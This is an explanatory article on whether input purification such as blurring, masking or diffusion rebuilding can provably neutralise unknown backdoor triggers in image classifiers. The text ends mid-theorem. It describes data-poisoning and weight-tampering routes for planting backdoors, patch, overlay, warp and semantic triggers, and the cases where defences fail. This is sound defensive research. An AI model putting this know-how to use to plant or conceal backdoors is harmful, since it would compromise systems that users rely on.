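# Can Input Purification Provably Remove a Backdoor When the Trigger Is Unknown?

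## Backdoors and the idea of purifying the input

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that makes it give an output the attacker chose whenever the input contains a signal called the trigger. On other inputs the model works as its users expect, so an ordinary accuracy test does not reveal the backdoor. Input purification is a defence that leaves the model unchanged and alters each input before the model receives it. The aim is to disable any trigger while preserving enough of the input for a correct answer. The defender usually does not know what the trigger looks like, or whether one exists. Tests of such a defence cover only the triggers the testers thought of. A proof would have to specify which other triggers it covers, and under what assumptions.

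Most of the research concerns image classifiers, models that choose one label for a picture from a fixed list. In an example from *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026), an attacker adds a small patch of pixels to a photo of a church, and a backdoored classifier then labels the photo "dog". For images of 256 by 256 pixels, the patch measures 9 by 9, or about 0.1% of the picture. "Dog" is the target label, the wrong answer that the attacker wants, and "church" is the clean label, the correct answer for the original photo.

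### How a backdoor gets into a model

The most studied way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker takes some photos of churches, trucks and so on, adds the patch to each, labels them all "dog" and slips them into the training set. The patch is the one thing these photos share, so a classifier that learns to fit them learns to connect the patch with "dog", while still fitting the clean photos. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that this works even when the attacker knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data. In a face-recognition training set of about 600,000 images, about 50 poisoned samples were enough to make the model classify over 90% of triggered inputs as the target person.

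An untrusted supplier has far more freedom. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays someone else to train a model, or who downloads a trained one and adapts it. The supplier can add poisoned samples, change the training procedure or set the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) by hand. The model still passes when the user checks its accuracy on data the supplier has never seen. Their best-known case is a street-sign classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when it has a particular sticker on it. When they retrained a backdoored model of US signs to recognise Swedish ones, the trigger still lowered its accuracy by 25% on average.

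Attackers can also alter the weights after training. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes tampering with published model files, poisoned general-purpose image encoders that pass a backdoor on to every classifier built on them, and attacks that flip single bits in the memory of the machine running the model. Inspecting the training data would catch none of these. A purifier handles only inputs, so the procedure is the same whichever route the attacker took. The route still affects how well purification works, because an attacker who controls all of training can also shape how the model responds to purified images.

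### Kinds of trigger

A patch is a small local pattern, such as the square on the church photo. It may be a digital edit or a real sticker in front of the camera.

A blended overlay spreads a faint second image over the whole picture. Chen and colleagues mix an image x with a pattern k as αk + (1 − α)x, where α is the blend ratio. With α = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern pixel of brightness 200 becomes 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 120. The pattern may be random noise or a recognisable picture, such as the Hello Kitty cartoon that Chen and colleagues used.

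*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a warp of the whole image as its trigger, so there is no added object to cut out. The attacker chooses a coarse grid of points, gives each a small random displacement, interpolates smoothly between these displacements and shifts every pixel accordingly. Every image that carries the trigger has the same warp. During training the attacker also includes images with other random warps under their correct labels, which teaches the model to respond only to the trigger warp.

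Semantic triggers are ordinary features of a scene. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) lists green cars, cars with racing stripes and cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes as examples. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that an attacker who relies on such a feature need not modify the input, since the feature can already be there. If a backdoor makes a model label every church with a red car parked outside as "dog", then removing the trigger means removing a real car from an unaltered photograph. Semantic triggers can overlap with patch triggers. Chen and colleagues used reading glasses as a trigger for face recognition, and glasses are both a local pattern and a normal thing to find on a face.

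### Purification, detection and repair

Many defences look for suspicious inputs and reject them. STRIP, for example, perturbs an input repeatedly and measures how much the predicted label varies, because a strong trigger tends to hold the label fixed while the rest of the picture changes. Rejection warns the user but provides no label, which is not always acceptable. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019), an early purifier for backdoors, gives the example of a self-driving car that must respond in time to a stop sign with a sticker on it and cannot discard the image.

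Other defences repair the model by pruning suspect neurons or retraining on clean data. These require access to the model's weights and generally some data. *BackdoorBox* (2023), a software toolbox for backdoor research, therefore lists input pre-processing separately from model repair, poison suppression during training and the diagnosis of suspicious samples.

Purification is harder than rejection in one respect, because it must yield the right label for both triggered and clean inputs. However, it does not require establishing that a backdoor exists, which is an advantage because cryptographic methods can hide some backdoors from every efficient test. In practice the categories overlap. DataElixir, one of the purifiers in Yu and colleagues' comparison, first flags images that look poisoned and leaves the rest unchanged, so it does not remove triggers that its detector misses.

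### What the defender has to work with

The most important setting here is black-box and zero-shot. Black-box access means the defender can send inputs to the model and read its outputs but cannot see its parameters, as when a company uses a vendor's model over the internet. *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses "zero-shot" for a defence that works without prior knowledge of the attack and without any clean or poisoned sample images. The defender also does not know which photos carry a trigger, and so has to purify all of them, including the clean ones. The attacker may poison the data or change the weights, and can choose any trigger.

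Papers differ on what a query returns. In *Mask and Restore*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023) assume that the defender gets only the final label. *ODPure* (2026) applies the same strict setting to models that locate objects in a scene, and lets the defender see the predicted boxes and their class scores. Februus falls outside this setting because it uses the model's internal gradients to find the suspect region and needs clean, though unlabelled, images to train its restorer.

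The stronger zero-shot methods still rely on a second network already trained on large numbers of ordinary pictures, and the defender has to trust that network. Yu and colleagues state this assumption for the image-tagging model they use. Shi and colleagues also assume that engineered triggers are subtle and unlikely to occur in the second network's training pictures. That is plausible if the trigger is a square of random pixels, but not if it is a red car.

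### Disrupt, rebuild, classify

The usual pipeline damages the image enough to break the trigger, restores the scene content lost in the process, and passes the result to the suspect model. Existing methods fall into three families, according to how they damage the image and whether they repair it.

Some defences apply a simple transformation to the image without repairing it. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, noticed that many backdoors respond to a patch only near the position it had in training, and that shifting the patch by two or three pixels can be enough to disable it. Their defence therefore classifies a transformed copy T(x) instead of the image x. One version, ShrinkPad, shrinks a 32-by-32 image to 28 by 28 and pads it back to full size with a randomly placed blank border. The defender doesn't need to know where the patch is. But an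 overlay may not be as fragile as a patch, and any transformation strong enough to disable a robust trigger is likely to damage the image of the church too.

Masking and refilling tries to change only the part of the image that contains the trigger. The method of Sun and colleagues, BDMAE, divides the image into a 14-by-14 grid of squares and hides a random 75% of them. A masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing parts of images, then reconstructs the hidden squares. Many rounds of this give each square two scores, one for how far its reconstruction departs from the original and one for how often the model's label changed when the square was hidden. The method replaces the squares with high scores and leaves the rest of the image intact. It assumes that the trigger sits in a small area rather than spreading across the image as a blended overlay or a warp does, and Sun and colleagues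 limit their claims to these local triggers.

The third family adds noise or blur to the whole image and rebuilds it with a diffusion model, a generative model that has learned to remove Gaussian noise step by step. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, define a fixed forward process that turns an image into noise, and train a network to run it backwards. The state after t forward steps is

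xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the original image, as a list of pixel values scaled between −1 and 1, and xₜ is the noisy image. The noise ε is fresh Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each pixel value with mean 0 and variance 1. Each step s has a preset noise level βₛ, and ᾱₜ is the product of (1 − βₛ) over the first t steps, so it falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that one formula can replace t separate steps because each step shrinks the signal a little and adds independent noise, so the shrinking factors multiply and the noise terms combine into a single Gaussian.

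Ho and colleagues use 1,000 steps, with β rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule, the image after 100 steps is about 0.95 times the original plus 0.32 times the noise. After 500 steps the weights are about 0.28 and 0.96, and little of the church is visible.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) turned this into a defence called DiffPure, which adds noise to the input up to a small step t*, runs the reverse process from there, and then classifies the result. It was designed for adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that an attacker computes to fool an honestly trained model. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the trigger first and the model then learns to respond to it. The step t* has to be chosen carefully because, as *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) notes, too much noise destroys the content of the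 picture and too little leaves the attacker's change in place.

If the input is the church plus a trigger, the formula shows that the forward process shrinks both by the same factor √ᾱₜ, so noise alone does not single out the trigger. Anything that favours the church over the trigger has to come from the reverse process, which pulls the image towards the kind of picture the diffusion model was trained on.

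ZIP, the method of Shi and colleagues, first blurs the photo instead of adding noise to it, and in some cases also converts it to greyscale. It then starts the diffusion model from pure noise and steers the reverse steps to match the blurred photo, so that the photo supplies the coarse structure and the model generates the fine detail. Yu and colleagues also steer the restoration with descriptive tags, such as "church tower" and "sky".

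### Measuring success

Three percentages describe how a purifier performs with a given backdoored model. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of clean inputs that the model labels correctly after purification. If testers purify 1,000 clean photos and the model labels 920 correctly, CA is 92%.

For the other two, suppose they add the trigger to 900 photos of things other than dogs and purify the results. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label, so if 45 come out as "dog", ASR is 5%. Poisoned accuracy (PA), which Shi and colleagues introduced, is the share that receive their clean label, so if 720 do, PA is 80%. The remaining 135 photos get some other wrong label. A low ASR alone doesn't show that a purifier works. A purifier that turned every photo into a grey rectangle would bring ASR to zero, as long as the model did not classify grey rectangles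 as dogs, but it would ruin PA and CA.

Published figures also depend on whether they include photos of real dogs. Li and colleagues leave these photos out of ASR, while the formula in Abbasi and colleagues' survey averages over all test images. If 100 of 1,000 test photos show dogs, a perfect purifier has an ASR of 0% under Li and colleagues' definition and 10% under the survey's formula. When PA includes the dog photos, an undefended model that calls every triggered photo a dog can still have a PA of 10%.

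Proofs about purifiers often use a different quantity, total variation distance. Many purifiers are random, so the same photo can yield different outputs, each with some probability. The total variation distance between two such distributions P and Q is the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A. It ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they never overlap. Suppose the model labels the purified clean church "church" in 90% of runs, "dog" in 2% and something else in 8%. For the purified triggered church, the figures are 84%, 7% and 9%. The probabilities differ most for the event "church", so the distance between these label distributions is 0.06.

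The same measure applies to whole images, where it covers every event that can be defined on an image. If the trigger moves a single pixel value from 0 to 1, the distance between the clean and triggered versions of that value, on the schedule of Ho and colleagues, is about 0.86 after 100 noising steps and 0.12 after 500. But a 9-by-9 colour patch changes 243 such values. If each moves by 1, the distance between the two noisy images is still about 0.98 after 500 steps.

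## What a guarantee would have to say, and why none can cover every trigger

A "guarantee" for a purifier can mean any of four claims, which discussions of purification often conflate. Here x is the clean photo, x′ is the same photo with a trigger, g is the purifier and f is the suspect model, so f(g(x′)) is the final label.

| Claim | Condition | For the church photo with the patch |
|---|---|---|
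| Closeness | g(x′) differs little from x | The purified picture is almost the same as the original photo |
| Target avoidance | f(g(x′)) is not the target label | The answer is not "dog" |
| Agreement | f(g(x′)) = f(g(x)) | The answer is the one the purified original would get |
| Correctness | f(g(x′)) is the clean label | The answer is "church" |

Users want the purified image to get the correct label. Shi and colleagues state a slightly different goal, that it should get f(x), the label the model gives to the untouched original x. The two goals are the same whenever the model is right about x.

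Closeness implies none of the other three. Suppose a purifier returns the church photo exactly, except that it leaves the 9-by-9 patch in place. Only 243 of the photo's 196,608 colour values are wrong. Even if each of those is off by 1 on the scale from −1 to 1, the average error is about 0.001, yet the model still answers "dog". Limiting the error of each value doesn't help either, because the attacker can make the model sensitive to tiny changes. For example, the model could answer "dog" whenever one particular value exceeds 0.301. If that value is 0.300 in the original and 0.302 in the purified copy, the label changes. Closeness guarantees the same label only if the model's answer is constant within that distance of x, which depends on the model.

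Target avoidance does not imply correctness, since the purified photo of the church may be classified as "garage". In tests, a purifier can therefore have a low ASR without a high PA. Agreement does not imply correctness either. If a purifier blurs every photo until the church tower looks like a lighthouse, the predictions with and without the trigger can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

Agreement is still useful because a defender can combine it with accuracy on clean images. For a random purifier, agreement has to be stated in terms of probabilities, as a bound δ on the total variation distance between the two label distributions. Adding the trigger can then lower the probability of the answer "church" by at most δ.

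Closeness in total variation carries over to labels, unlike closeness in pixel distance. If the distributions of g(x) and g(x′), taken as whole images, are within δ of each other in total variation, then the label distributions are also within δ for any model, because every event about the label is also an event about the image.

### What the guarantee has to fix

A guarantee also needs a stated range. Written out in full, a guarantee of correctness has the form

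for every trigger τ in T, every model f in F and every image x in X:
Pr[ f(g(τ(x))) = clean label of x ] ≥ 1 − η

Here τ(x) is the image with the trigger added, the probability is over the purifier's randomness, and η is the failure rate the defender accepts. A second statement, with x in place of τ(x), covers clean images.

The defender has to choose g before learning τ. If the defender knew τ first, the problem would often be trivial, because they could paint over the patch.

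T has to contain more than the trigger the attacker trained into the model. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports other small changes that still activated a backdoor after a defence had cut the original trigger's success to chance level. It found them by searching for changes that push the model's internal features in the same direction as the original trigger. So far, the search has to fit each alternative trigger to one image and one model, but an attacker who trained the model has everything needed to run it.

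A dangerous trigger also doesn't have to work on every input. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) defines backdoor detection as deciding whether a patch exists that forces the target label on all inputs in a given set. For networks made of ReLU units, a standard building block, this problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most complexity theorists believe to be harder than NP. A guarantee of the form above is much easier to refute, because it fails if one trigger in T fools one model in F on one image more often than η allows.

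For F, a guarantee about one particular model can rely on measurements of that model, but a guarantee about every model has to be derived, in practice, from the images, using total variation. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) studies mitigators, procedures that use a possibly backdoored model to produce trustworthy outputs without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. Some of its guarantees cover every input and every model with high enough average accuracy, however malicious, with a tiny failure probability over the mitigator's random choices. These guarantees assume that the correct labels follow a simple pattern, such as a nearly linear function. Under that assumption, the mitigator's answer is essentially the same as one from a model the attacker did not influence, but it is not guaranteed to be the true label.

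For X, one question is who picks the image. PA is an average over test photos, so it can hide complete failure on one class. If a test has 100 triggered photos from each of nine classes, a purifier that gets every photo right in eight classes and every stop sign wrong has a PA of 89%. Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker pick the input while nature fixes the task. They point out that in a model from around the same time by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, the attacker picks the task and the input is random.

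Finally, η applies to a single run. If an attacker can resubmit the same image, the purifier makes new random choices each time, so a 2% chance of failure per attempt becomes an 87% chance of at least one failure in 100 independent attempts.

### The same picture with two histories

Suppose T contains every possible change to an image. Then no purifier can guarantee correctness. The argument has three premises.

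The purifier receives only an image. It may draw random numbers and query the model, but it has no record of how the image was produced.

If T has no limits, some triggered image of class a is identical to a natural image of class b. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, gives each photo one label even if it shows several things. Suppose it includes a photo of a retriever holding a tennis ball, labelled "tennis ball". An attacker could take a photo of the same dog without the ball, labelled "retriever", and add the ball as a trigger. The result can match the natural photo pixel for pixel.

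The guarantee demands the clean label in both cases, which means "tennis ball" for the natural photo and "retriever" for the altered one.

These premises conflict. The purifier receives the same input both times, so the model's answers have the same distribution. If the model answers "tennis ball" with probability p, its error rate is 1 − p on the natural photo and at least p on the altered one. The two rates add to at least 1, so one of them is at least a half.

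Exact matches may be rare, but near matches cause a milder form of the same trouble. Let P be the distribution of natural images of class b, and Q the distribution of triggered images of class a. Let h(z) be the probability that label b comes out when the purifier receives image z, and write E_P[h] and E_Q[h] for its average under each distribution. Then

error on clean b = 1 − E_P[h]

error on triggered a ≥ E_Q[h]

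since b is a wrong answer for a triggered image of class a. Adding the two lines gives

error on clean b + error on triggered a ≥ 1 − (E_P[h] − E_Q[h]) ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

where TV is the total variation distance. The last step holds because h lies between 0 and 1, and the average of such a function can differ between P and Q by at most TV(P, Q). Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove the corresponding bound for detection. In its simplest case, a detector that knows both distributions and faces each with equal probability errs at least ½ − ½TV(P, Q) of the time, which is half of the sum above.

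Suppose the natural tennis-ball photos and the altered retriever photos differ only in how often the ball is large, medium or small. The shares are 60%, 30% and 10% among the natural photos, and 30%, 40% and 30% among the altered ones. The two differ most on the event "large", so the distance is 0.30 and the two error rates add up to at least 0.70. If the defender allows at most 10% errors on natural tennis-ball photos, at least 60% of the altered retrievers get a wrong label. A system that answers "tennis ball" for large balls and "retriever" for the rest meets the 0.70 bound exactly, with error rates of 40% on the natural photos and 30% on the altered ones.

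The bound weakens as the distance between P and Q approaches 1. A real photo has hundreds of thousands of colour values, and a crude digital edit leaves traces in them that can separate P from Q almost completely. The argument therefore rules out a guarantee for every trigger, but one that covers only crude edits may still be possible. An attacker could make P and Q overlap more by putting a real ball in front of the camera instead of editing the photo.

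A large distance between the clean and triggered distributions also may not be enough for a defender who doesn't know what triggered images are like. Pichler and colleagues consider a detector that knows the clean distribution exactly but not the triggered one. If the data can take infinitely many values, then for every such detector there is some clean distribution and some attack for which it does no better than chance. This remains true even if the two distributions must be at least 0.999 apart, though not if they never overlap. Digital images take finitely many values, but a universal detector with 10% error would still need more than 10^3,697 training images for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 images. A corollary extends the result to detecting whether a single test input carries a trigger. The theorem does not limit purifiers directly, because they do not have to detect anything,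 but it is relevant to cases like the retriever, where giving the clean label both times would reveal which photos the attacker had altered. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can succeed in specific scenarios.

### Sunglasses, styles and very large changes

The premises look less secure for triggers that attackers have used. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, photographed ten volunteers with and without seven everyday objects and trained face-recognition models on the pictures. With a quarter of the training images poisoned, sunglasses had an attack success rate of 94% to 100% across three model designs, while accuracy on clean photos stayed at 99% to 100%. Earrings succeeded less often, at 58% to 85%, because the models are less sensitive to the edge of the face.

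A photo of Alice in sunglasses is a natural photo, and its clean label is still "Alice". The two-point bound applies only to the extent that the glasses hide what distinguishes Alice from other people. It does not rule out a purifier that removes sunglasses from every face and redraws the eyes, but the purifier would have to redraw them well enough for the model to recognise Alice.

The difficulty with sunglasses comes instead from the range of models the purifier must serve. Suppose it serves both a backdoored face recogniser that outputs "Bob" whenever it detects sunglasses and a clean classifier that sorts photos into "sunglasses" and "no sunglasses". Suppose also that both models detect sunglasses in exactly the same pictures. If a photo of Alice in sunglasses still registers as having sunglasses with probability q after purification, the face recogniser is wrong with probability at least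 q and the clean classifier with probability 1 − q. The errors again add up to at least 1, here without relying on any resemblance between two classes. The purifier can avoid this only if it is told which task it is serving or can infer the task from the labels the model returns.

A defender who knows the task can try to narrow down the trigger. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, rank natural triggers, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, for a compromised network. The real trigger was among their top five candidates 74% of the time, against 56% for brute-force search. That would help the defender choose what a purifier should remove, but the real trigger was still outside the top five in about a quarter of cases.

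A trigger can be a style, which is harder to remove than an object. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) lists writing style among the triggers that researchers have planted in language models. For images, the equivalent would be a sepia tint or the look of a watercolour. Neither changes which object the picture shows, so a purifier for an object classifier could in principle convert every picture to one neutral style. But the trigger might also be the season, the camera angle or the time of day. To be safe, the purifier would have to standardise everything that does not affect the label. If it did this completely, its output would carry only the information that determines the label. The purifier would then be a classifier itself, and the defender could use it instead of the suspect model.

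With a very large change, it becomes unclear what the right answer is. In the blended overlay αk + (1 − α)x, let x be the church and k a photo of a dog. At α = 0.2 the picture is a church with a faint dog over it, and at α = 0.9 most people would call it a dog. If the clean label is the label from before the trigger was added, the right answer is still "church" in both cases. A defender who knew k and α could recover the church by subtraction if the pixel values were exact. But ordinary image files round brightness to 256 levels. At α = 0.998 the church photo's whole range from black to white spans about half of one level, so rounding erases nearly all of it.

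A guarantee can deal with this by limiting the size of the change or by defining the right answer as the label a person would give the picture as received. Under the second approach, identical pictures always have the same right answer, so the third premise no longer holds. This definition is reasonable for the overlay but helps less with the retriever and the ball, because a person could fairly give either label.

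### Triggers as ordinary features

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that without assumptions about the structure of the training data or the attack, triggers are indistinguishable from features already in the data, so the task of finding poisoned examples is ill-defined.

They give several examples as evidence. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photos in ImageNet and left the label "cat" unchanged. Models trained on the result were more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a photo of something else. The poisoned photos are fairly realistic and every label is right, so it is hard to say what a filter should reject. In another example, they left the training set unchanged, and adding a tennis ball to a test photo made an ordinary ImageNet model answer "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which adding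 antlers to CIFAR-10 images made models more likely to answer "deer".

This argument is not a theorem. It rests on the fact that we have almost no formal description of natural images, so a defence has little to compare a suspected trigger with. It also concerns defenders who have the whole training set, whereas a zero-shot purifier has a single image.

Khaddaj and colleagues then examine the assumptions behind existing defences. Some assume that poisoned and clean examples separate in the model's internal features, but an attacker who knows this can make them overlap. Others assume that the trigger is small, which the hat is not. Still others assume that poisoned examples do not help the model with clean ones, which attacks that keep the correct labels can violate. Defences with certificates against poisoning may assume that a model can do well using only common features, though real data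 sets contain many rare features that matter. Wenger and colleagues similarly found that four leading defences did poorly against their physical triggers, mainly because the defences assumed that poisoned and clean inputs would cause different behaviour inside the model.

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. For a feature φ, let g_φ(k) be the model's average score on images with that feature when k training examples contain it, where the score measures how strongly the model favours the label given in the data set. The strength of φ at k is g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k), the change when one more example contains φ. A successful backdoor raises the average score from low with no poisoned examples to high with all of them, so the strength must be large somewhere in between.

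They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 in eight set-ups, training 100,000 models for each. In a set-up with 1.5% poisoned examples, they removed the 10% of training examples with the highest suspicion scores and retrained. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 20% to 85%, and clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. In a set-up with 5% poisoning, the assumption failed when they trained models on random halves of the data, because extra poisoned examples showed no effect. It held when they used smaller random subsets. These results show how much a defender can achieve by making an explicit assumption, although a defender with only black-box access could not run the method.

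Later work has mostly supported the argument or added structure to get around it. Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026), in *Statistical Adversaries*, searched unpoisoned ImageNet data for patterns strongly linked to particular labels. These patterns changed predictions predictably, and the effect transferred between model architectures. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) found something similar in OpenAI's official CLIP text encoder, part of a model that links text with images. An optimised input feature dominated the encoder's output across different sentences, much as an implanted trigger would. The paper addresses this by examining how the training loss changes around such a feature, because backdoored models have smoother and more symmetric basins there. This method requires access to the model's internals.

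The most direct reply comes from *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), a paper on models of computer code, which argues that the danger lies in a model's abnormal reliance on a feature, whatever the feature is. A red car is harmless in itself, and the fault is in a model whose output depends more on the car than on an entire church in the same image. The distinction is sensible, although the paper concedes that the boundary is not always clear in practice. The evidence of abnormal reliance is in the model, not the image, so a purifier that never queries the model cannot use it.

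Kaneko shows that if an attacker installs a backdoor purely through the labels of m poisoned examples, and the training method is public, a defender with m labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs can run the same training and obtain a model that fires on nearly the same inputs as the attacker's. Such a defender can therefore reconstruct any trigger rule that this kind of poisoning can install, even one that depends on a secret key. The result does not apply to a zero-shot defender, who has no labelled examples of the trigger.

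### If triggers are faint and unnatural

One objection is that real attackers would not use just any trigger. They want a faint one, so that people overlook it, and an unnatural one, so that ordinary inputs do not set it off by accident. *ODPure* builds on this idea, describing triggers as "high-frequency, out-of-distribution artifacts" that a diffusion model cannot restore consistently after heavy corruption, whereas it can restore the structure of real objects.

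The objection has some force, but an attacker needs less than it assumes. A trigger only has to be rare in the test data to go unnoticed in an accuracy test. Sunglasses may be absent from a set of passport photos but common in the pictures used to train the diffusion model. A trigger also doesn't have to be faint if it looks innocent, and a visitor wearing sunglasses won't alarm anyone watching a door camera.

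Published research also doesn't establish what real triggers are like. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most tests used simple, visible patches. Only nine of the papers reported any measure of how stealthy the attack was. Researchers chose these triggers, so they are weak evidence of what a determined attacker would pick.

Still, a suitably precise version of the assumption is enough for a proof. Suppose that a trigger moves an image by at most a distance r, that any two natural images with different labels are more than 2r apart, and that the model labels every natural image correctly, so no natural image sets off the backdoor. Let the purifier replace each input with the nearest natural image, n, which requires no information about the trigger. The original photo x is within r of the triggered input, so n is too, and x and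 n are at most 2r apart. They therefore have the same label, and the model assigns that label to n. A clean photo is its own nearest natural image, so it passes through unchanged.

The earlier examples show how each condition can fail. A warp can break the first because it may be invisible and still move an image far in pixel distance, since shifting a sharp edge by one pixel changes the pixel values along it by the edge's full contrast. The retriever with the ball breaks the second condition because one picture can carry either label. A real red car outside a church breaks the third because the photo is natural but still sets off the backdoor.

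Also, nobody has a list of all natural images to search in practice. Diffusion purifiers use a trained generative model instead, so a proof about them must account for the model's errors as well as the trigger's size.

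## What the zero-shot purification theorem proves

ZIP, a purifier by Shi and colleagues that blurs an image and then rebuilds it, is the main example of a zero-shot purifier with a theorem behind it. The mathematics supports two claims. If the blur erases a trigger completely, the trigger has no effect on the output, whatever the model. If the blur leaves part of the trigger, that part ends up in the purified image. These claims are narrower than the conclusion Shi and colleagues draw from the theorem, which is that the purified image preserves the essential information in the original and that the trigger "is likely to be destroyed". They also tested a different program from the one in the theorem, and for at least one kind of trigger the difference seems to determine whether the defence works.

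### What a blur keeps and what it discards

ZIP begins with a linear operation A. For a blur, A is average pooling, which divides the picture into blocks of, say, 4 by 4 pixels and averages each block into a single pixel, separately for each colour channel. A second operation, A† (the pseudo-inverse of A), brings the picture back to full size by copying each average to every pixel in its block. Averaging the copies gives the same averages again, so AA†A = A.

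Any image x then splits into two parts:

x = A†Ax + (I − A†A)x

Here I is the operation that leaves an image unchanged. A†Ax is a blocky version of the image, which A keeps. The rest is the detail that A discards, which is each pixel's difference from its block average. These differences sum to zero within each block, so applying A to them gives zero.

For example, if x = (0.5, 0.3, −0.2, −0.4) is a row of four grey pixels from the church photo and A averages them in pairs, then Ax = (0.4, −0.3). The kept part is (0.4, 0.4, −0.3, −0.3) and the discarded part is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1).

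Shi and colleagues write the triggered photo as x′ = x + p. This covers every kind of trigger, since p is just the difference between the two photos and can vary from one photo to the next, as it does with a warp. The blurred input is

b = Ax′ = Ax + Ap

At full size, the trace of the trigger in b is A†Ap. How much of the trigger this retains depends on the pattern:

| Trigger p | Blurred trigger Ap | Trace at full size, A†Ap |
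|---|---|---|
| (0.2, −0.2, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0.2, 0, 0) |
| (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0.2, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0.2, −0.2, 0) | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1) |

The triggers (0.2, −0.2, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0.2, 0, 0) change the same two pixels by the same magnitude, but the blur erases the first trigger and keeps all of the second. A single bright pixel, (0.4, 0, 0, 0), is the sum of these two triggers, so the blur spreads it over both pixels instead of removing it. If the attacker moves the first trigger one pixel to the right, the blur no longer fully erases it, because the trigger straddles two blocks and leaves a coarse step in brightness.

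### How the blurred photo guides the diffusion model

ZIP uses the diffusion model to replace the detail that the blur discarded. At step t of the reverse process, the network receives the current noisy image zₜ and returns ε̂ₜ, its estimate of the noise in that image. Rearranging the forward formula gives an estimate of the clean picture:

s = (zₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂ₜ) / √ᾱₜ

Without guidance, the process would produce some random natural picture. ZIP therefore retains only the detail in s and takes the kept part from the photo. If the defender knew the trigger, the right estimate would be

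s* = A†b − A†Ap + (I − A†A)s

because A†b − A†Ap equals A†Ax, the kept part of the clean photo. A zero-shot defender can compute everything in this formula except A†Ap. ZIP drops that term and uses

ŝ = A†b + (I − A†A)s

It then recombines ŝ with the estimated noise to get ẑₜ = √ᾱₜ · ŝ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂ₜ and applies the ordinary reverse step to ẑₜ to obtain zₜ₋₁.

In the four-pixel example, with the trigger (0.2, 0.2, 0, 0), the blurred input is b = (0.6, −0.3). Suppose the diffusion network works perfectly, so that the detail in s is exactly the original's, (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1). Then ŝ = (0.7, 0.5, −0.2, −0.4), which is the triggered row x′. Perfect restoration brings back the triggered photo whenever the blur preserves the whole trigger.

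Shi and colleagues give several reasons for dropping the term. One is that it appears in the noisy image as √ᾱₜ · A†Ap, and √ᾱₜ is tiny at the start of the reverse process, about 0.006 on the schedule of Ho and colleagues. But the blurred photo is multiplied by the same factor, so the trigger's share of the guidance is the same at every step. They also argue that attackers prefer faint triggers. That limits the size of A†Ap, but a backdoored model may have learned to respond to a faint trigger. Their best reason is that most known triggers contain a lot of fine detail, which a blur averages away.

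The replacement formula comes from image restoration. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2022), in *Zero-Shot Image Restoration Using Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model*, use it in a method called DDNM to sharpen, colour or complete damaged photos. They also show that if the damaged photo contains extra noise n, so that b = Ax + n, the term A†n enters the estimate at every step. A trigger is the case n = Ap. They treat the A†n term as a defect and build a second version, DDNM⁺, to reduce it, but DDNM⁺ requires the noise strength to be known and treats the noise as roughly Gaussian. A defender does not know a trigger's strength, and an attacker has no reason to make it Gaussian.

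### The lemma, the theorem and the corollary

The theorem compares two runs of the reverse process that use the same random numbers. One is the real run, zₜ, which drops the trigger term. The other is an imaginary run, yₜ, in which the defender knows the trigger and uses s*. If dropping the term had no side effects, the two would differ at step t by √ᾱₜ · A†Ap, the trigger's trace scaled to that noise level. Any further difference is the error:

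dₜ = zₜ − (yₜ + √ᾱₜ · A†Ap)

Let uₜ be the change in the diffusion network's noise estimate when the trigger term √ᾱₜ · A†Ap is added to yₜ. Under Lemma 3.1, uₜ is Gaussian if the network's noise estimates are Gaussian.

Theorem 3.2 bounds the part of the error that a blur would show:

‖A dₜ‖ ≤ cₜ · ‖A‖ · ‖uₜ₊₁‖

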